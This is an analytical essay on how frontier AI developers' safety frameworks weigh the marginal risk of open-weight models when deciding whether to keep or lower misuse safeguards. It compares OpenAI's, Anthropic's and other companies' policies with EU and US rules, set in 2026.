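Mozilla can write one repair and send it to 200 million people within days, but protecting people against a new disease takes much longer. The first authorised Covid-19 vaccine came about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was exceptionally fast, and most of the world's population waited longer for a dose. If open-weight models also trailed closed ones by four to seven months in biology, a vaccine started at the beginning of that delay would not be ready by the end of it.

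The harm could also come from a single release of a virus, in which case a delay may not reduce it unless the countermeasures are ready by the time the delay ends.

Preparations that work against many diseases make better use of the time. Toner suggests screening synthetic DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment, expanding disease monitoring, and developing broad-spectrum antivirals and the capacity to scale up vaccine production. She says she is not a biosecurity expert and offers this list as a sketch. A government could buy masks or tighten screening within months, but new antivirals would take years. In 2025 she thought it was already clear that models would soon help novices make known pathogens, so in her view that adaptation period had begun.

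The delay may be longer for biology than for hacking, because developers can filter dangerous biology out of the training data with less damage to a model's useful abilities. If every leading open-weight developer did this, misusers who lack the filtered data might have to wait well over seven months.

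## How company policies and governments treat marginal risk

An AI company that expects an open-weight model to match its agent within months might decide some of its safeguards are no longer worth keeping. Several companies have reserved the right to do this in their safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and how they will protect against each one. Thirteen organisations had published a framework by October 2025, when Williams and colleagues surveyed them for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London non-profit. At least six took competitors' models into account: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

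### OpenAI's conditions for lowering its safeguards

OpenAI added a clause on marginal risk to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The clause covers cases where another leading developer builds or releases a system that reaches OpenAI's "High" or "Critical" level without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that this has happened, it may lower the safeguards it requires in that area, such as cybersecurity, on three conditions:

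- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI did not limit the clause to closed competitors, so the release of an open-weight model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro could presumably trigger it if the model reached "High". The promise to remain more protective would then constrain OpenAI very little. A private copy of K3.1 Pro has no system-level safeguards, so OpenAI could drop most of its protections and still keep the promise.

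OpenAI's decision would therefore depend mostly on the condition about overall risk, but OpenAI gives no figure for a "meaningful" increase. In the earlier hypothetical case, safeguards block 80% of attempts, 90% of blocked misusers switch, and those who switch do 90% as well. Of 1,000 attempts, 848 succeed with the safeguards and 1,000 without them. Removing the safeguards would therefore increase successful attacks by 18%, even though nearly everyone had a good alternative.

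The condition also counts only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The hacker whose agents broke into about 100 companies in autumn 2026 caused far less harm than that. OpenAI's safeguards also address lesser harms, but the company could meet this condition while making ordinary break-ins more common.

The clause also applies to a whole area of capability, even though the gap between open and closed models varies by task. AISI found K3.1 Pro comparable to Claude Mythos 5 on three simulated networks, but only OpenAI's newest models had beaten AISI's hardest one. If OpenAI relaxed all its cybersecurity safeguards because of K3.1 Pro, it would also give misusers abilities that K3.1 Pro lacks. To satisfy its own condition, OpenAI could relax them only for tasks that open-weight models already do well.

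OpenAI uses different baselines at different stages. When it decides which capabilities are dangerous enough to track, its baseline is what people could do with the tools of about 2021, so a new open-weight model doesn't change it. When it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, its Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk from other companies' models and what is publicly known about their safeguards. Open-weight models can therefore influence an ordinary release decision without OpenAI invoking the clause. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, but the three conditions don't apply to these decisions.

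If OpenAI keeps its promise to acknowledge any use of the clause, outsiders will know when it is used. In September 2026, OpenAI blocked GPT-6 Astra from writing exploits instead of loosening its safeguards, even though Z.ai had published the weights of GLM-5.3, which can write exploits, only weeks earlier.

### Anthropic's change of starting point

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024, Anthropic broadened this exception so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection, because the extra risk from its own models would be small. It kept the broader exception in May 2025. Anthropic promised to acknowledge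 the overall risk and to press the US government to regulate, but unlike OpenAI it did not promise to stay stricter than the other developer.

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this exception in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic used to commit to strong future protections, which it could lower if others did not match them. It now commits to weaker protections and will strengthen them if others do the same or if it has a clear lead. For example, Anthropic used to commit to protecting future models' weights against theft by the most capable states, but now recommends this to the industry instead.

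Anthropic did not weaken any of its existing protections. Whatever other companies do, it also plans to keep at least its current safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, including classifiers, access checks and rewards for reporting jailbreaks. If an open-weight developer released a model that could help a novice make a known pathogen, Anthropic would still expect to keep its classifiers, whereas OpenAI's clause might allow OpenAI to relax its own.

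The policy gives much less assurance about hacking. Williams and Freund point out that version 3.0 dropped the earlier references to cyber operations. The July update, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has no separate threshold for them, so Claude's refusals to write exploits presumably depend on Anthropic's other policies.

An appendix to version 3.4 sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations. The first two concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as ones that can automate AI research or dramatically speed up AI progress.

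| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and clearly no competitor will soon | Delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong case for safety | Match or exceed their protection, and delay until it can |
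| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table leaves out the case where a competitor has an equally capable model with weak protection, which an open-weight release could create. Anthropic could still choose to pause then. If it went ahead, it would have to follow its rules on marginal risk, which apply when industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic justifies its decision partly by pointing to other developers' models. It must then publish a comparison with competitors, explain how it affected the decision, set out the benefits of continuing, and report what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument about other developers' models plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report.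 Anthropic also promises to say when its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models.

These rules make the argument harder to use quietly, but they don't limit how far Anthropic can lower its safeguards. OpenAI has such a limit, but it is weak against an open-weight model.

Anthropic wrote in February, and again in July, that it was preparing for a situation that "has not yet arisen", in which one developer pauses to add protection while others go ahead without strong safeguards. Williams and Freund disliked the rewritten policy at first because it dropped Anthropic's commitment to pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable. They came to view it more favourably, partly because the old exception gave Anthropic an incentive to argue that it was adding little risk even when that was untrue. They still worry that other companies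 will copy the weaker commitments without the new reporting.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

The other four companies gave less detail. The table shows their policies at the time of GovAI's survey in October 2025.

| Company | Comparison with other models | What the comparison can change |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Public models that are about as capable but less well secured | How strongly it protects its weights from theft |
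| Meta | Whether a catastrophe could happen without "this particular model" | Whether the model counts as a critical risk |
| Microsoft | Available tools, including open-weight models | How dangerous it rates the model |
| Amazon | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search | Whether the model crosses a danger threshold |

Microsoft is the only one of the four that explicitly includes open-weight models. Amazon's "existing tools" might include them too. In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of safety measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September but kept its warning that some measures do much less good when only one company takes them.

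It matters when a company compares its model with what is already available. Under OpenAI's policy, a model that can automate serious cyberattacks is still rated "High" after a competitor releases a similar one, so any lowering of the safeguards is a visible exception. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon make the comparison while deciding whether their model is dangerous in the first place. If they conclude that it adds little to what is already available, their frameworks may never require stronger safeguards, and there is no exception to announce.

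Meta's test could also miss a risk that two companies' models share. Suppose Meta and a competitor each have a model that could guide the same catastrophic attack. An attacker without access to one model could use the other, so if both companies applied the test literally, neither model would count as a critical risk. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

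### Objections to using a competitor as the baseline

Williams and colleagues doubt that companies know enough about each other's models to make these comparisons safely. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model had crossed the threshold for stronger protection. A competitor's model is even harder to judge, because the developer may exaggerate the model's abilities or keep some safeguards confidential. Commercial pressure could also make a company more inclined to believe its rivals are careless.

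This objection is weaker when the competitor's model has open weights. Anyone with the hardware can download and test GLM-5.3, and a private copy has no hidden classifiers. A company could still choose a convenient test, such as the index of general ability on which K3.1 Pro beat GPT-6 Astra. Even a thorough test can't show whether misusers know about the open model, can easily switch to it, and would gain nothing from using it alongside the company's own.

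Another objection is that the least careful developer sets the standard for everyone. One company lowers its safeguards, its competitors follow to avoid losing business, and each can justify its decision by pointing to the others. OpenAI's promise to stay stricter than its competitor would limit this decline if every company made it. Suppose company A has stronger safeguards than company B. A could lower its safeguards until they were only slightly stronger than B's, but B could not lower its own in response because they would still be weaker than A's. Neither company would fall below B's original level. If B is an open-weight developer, however, that level could be close to no safeguards at all.

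Standards can also decline slowly through risk creep. This gets worse when a company overestimates how dangerous its competitor's model is, because it will then underestimate how much risk it is adding.

Lowering a safeguard could also expose a company to lawsuits. A company that has introduced a safeguard against a particular harm would struggle to claim later that it couldn't have foreseen that harm. Williams and colleagues compare the situation to a worker who was exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two was enough to cause the disease. Each mine's owner could argue that the worker would have become ill anyway, but some courts would hold all of them liable. Williams and colleagues don't offer a full legal analysis, and a court might treat a criminal's use of an AI agent differently. But if OpenAI publicly acknowledged that it had weakened a safeguard, as its clause requires,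 a victim's lawyers would have useful evidence.

They also say that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it lower its safety standards because a competitor had killed more passengers. The comparison works well for accidents, such as a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice, because a company's safeguards protect its own customers even if its competitors are careless. It works less well for misuse, because a criminal refused by one company may lose little if the same help is available elsewhere.

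### Safeguards that other companies don't adopt

Companies say a safeguard may achieve little if nobody else adopts it. Google DeepMind described its recommendations for protecting weights as "of limited social utility" unless all leading developers follow them. Anthropic argues that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Williams and colleagues accept that it seems reasonable to scale back protections that don't make the world appreciably safer, particularly when they are expensive.

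Anthropic's argument applies more strongly to pausing development than to keeping a misuse classifier. A company that stops training new models can fall behind within months, whereas one whose agents refuse to write exploits may lose some customers but can keep improving its models. The claim that a safeguard achieves little also depends on how many blocked misusers switch to open-weight agents and how well they do afterwards, which the companies don't estimate in their policies.

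A company that acts alone can also influence others. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top". He describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had persuaded them to join. After a few have done this, he writes, the other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Amodei has an obvious interest in this account, but Williams and Freund provide some outside support. They report that eleven companies adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first one, and that these frameworks became a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

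Weaker commitments may spread in the same way. Anthropic broadened its exception for competitors in October 2024, and by the end of April 2025 the other five companies in GovAI's survey had all published language on marginal risk. The timing suggests that a leading company's exceptions can influence other companies as much as its promises do, although the five faced the same competition as Anthropic and may have acted independently.

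### Anthropic's pause on new releases

In November 2026 Anthropic held back its own models even though strong open-weight models were available. It had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, its most advanced ones, until it could improve its misuse classifiers, and the pause had delayed some launches. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, a separate decision that Johnson treats as part of the same delay.

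The weights of K3.1 Pro had been public for most of that month, but Anthropic accepted what Amodei calls "costly delays" rather than use open-weight models as an excuse to release its new models with the classifiers it had. That decision is better evidence of its priorities than a sentence in a policy.

But a company reasoning from marginal risk would also have paused. Anthropic was holding back models more capable than those it already sold, and the best open-weight models were still some months behind closed ones. Releasing the new models with weak classifiers could have given misusers abilities they couldn't get from open-weight models. A harder test would be whether Anthropic keeps a safeguard in place after open-weight models have caught up with the ability it restricts.

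The pause also did not keep misusers from other companies' closed agents. OpenAI was selling GPT-6.2 Astra by early December, so how much harm the pause prevented depends partly on OpenAI's safeguards. Defenders, meanwhile, had to wait for models that might have found flaws the existing ones missed.

Amodei does not want each company to make these decisions alone. He proposes legislation that would require companies to assess risks, undergo testing and audits, and admit outside evaluators. It would also limit how fast AI can improve itself and slow the most advanced development. According to Johnson, Amodei suggests that a federal centre could decide when a pause is justified. Such a legal requirement would address the companies' complaint about acting alone, at least for developers subject to US law.

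### What European and American rules allow

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how developers of the most capable models can comply with the EU's AI Act. It treats protecting a model's weights separately from protecting against harmful use. Williams and colleagues conclude that developers may take open-weight models into account when deciding how well to secure their own weights. This is reasonable because a thief gains nothing by stealing a model that is no better than one available for free.

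They find it less clear whether developers may make the same argument about safety measures such as refusals and classifiers. The reasoning about theft doesn't easily apply to these measures, because a closed agent comes with hardware, support and a working scaffold. It can therefore help people who want to misuse it but couldn't run a private copy of an equally capable model. Europe could reasonably allow weaker protection against theft of an outdated model's weights while still requiring the company to monitor its customers.

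OpenAI has a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for meeting the EU Code and a Californian law on frontier AI. Under it, OpenAI does not release a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level until it has added enough protection. This rule limits absolute risk, although the company can still consider other models when it assesses that risk. The framework also covers much smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does, including single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. OpenAI uses both frameworks, so a change that met the three conditions of the Preparedness Framework's marginal-risk clause might still be unacceptable under the second framework.

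The definitions in OpenAI's legal framework also include a comparison with public tools. The lowest of three tiers for hacking includes models whose help is "equivalent to publicly available resources". A downloadable model is arguably such a resource. If OpenAI reads the definition that way, an unchanged closed model could move to a lower tier because open-weight models had improved.

The US government has relied more on voluntary commitments. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Amodei argued that President Trump's executive order on AI should go further and make testing mandatory for risks including cyberattacks and biological weapons. In September Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026)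 describes as voluntary. The accord does not bind companies that haven't signed it.

CAISI, which tests models for the US government, has assessed the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. But Z.ai had already published GLM-5.2 when CAISI assessed it, so the results could warn defenders but not stop the release. The government has more control over closed models. When it used export controls against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic could still restrict access to them. Nobody could have restricted access to GLM-5.2 in the same way, because its weights were already on other people's machines.

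### The July 2026 dispute over open weights

In July, some US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Many technology companies responded with an open letter supporting open weights, and some people accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. Amodei replied in a statement published by Anthropic that the company had never advocated a ban.

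He accepted much of the letter. In his view, open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good because they cost nothing beyond the computing power to run them, increase competition and give customers more control. He also agreed that open-weight models may be riskier than closed ones. But banning American businesses from using them would not reduce that risk, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them.

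Such a ban could leave defenders worse off. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate its break-in after closed models had refused. Under a ban, a company in the same position might have had no capable model to use, while its attackers could keep using the downloaded model.

Amodei proposed three other measures. The first two are to restrict sales of advanced chips to China and to act against large-scale distillation of American models. He believes distillation lets Chinese developers come within a few months of the best American models despite having fewer chips. If he is right, making distillation harder would lengthen the lag and keep safeguards on closed agents useful for longer. His main reason for both measures, though, is to keep authoritarian governments from gaining military superiority, a concern that applies whether or not Chinese developers publish their models' weights.

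His third proposal, which bears most directly on misuse, is to require tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for hacking, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He pointed to recent industry proposals that would also cover models from any country, with open or closed weights, and thought the Trump administration was moving in this direction.

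Applying the same test to both kinds of model would avoid a rule that burdens closed developers but not open-weight ones. But open-weight developers would have fewer options if a model proved dangerous. A closed developer could add classifiers, restrict access and try again. An open-weight developer would have to remove the dangerous knowledge from the model itself or hold back the weights, because users can delete most other safeguards. Useful and harmful knowledge overlap heavily in hacking, so strict testing there might prevent the release of the most capable open-weight models even without a formal ban. Amodei would base that decision on test results, and mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on new training methods that might make open-weight models safer.

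Enforcement is a more serious problem. Amodei acknowledges that testing would have to be global to work, and that China's government would have to agree. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons is possible because a pandemic would threaten China too. Cooperation on hacking looks harder, since governments hack each other. If only American developers had to pass the tests, people could still download a Chinese model to misuse, and American companies would still have the same argument for lowering their safeguards.

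### Frameworks for open-weight developers

Safety measures by open-weight developers could change the baseline for marginal risk. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by Tse and colleagues, addresses such measures. Because altered copies can spread, developers have to consider how a model could behave after others modify it, as well as how it behaves on release.

OpenAI has adopted this principle for its own open-weight models. It treats publishing a model's weights as a change that can require a new risk assessment, and its framework calls for testing with the same access attackers will have. If the weights will be public, that includes training the model further, so OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss more dangerous before publishing it.

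An open-weight developer should also be more cautious than a closed one about using marginal risk to justify a release, because it can't undo the release. If Moonshot published a model on the grounds that GLM-5.3 was already available, and attacks then increased, Moonshot's model would still be available, and the next developer would include it in the baseline for its own decision.
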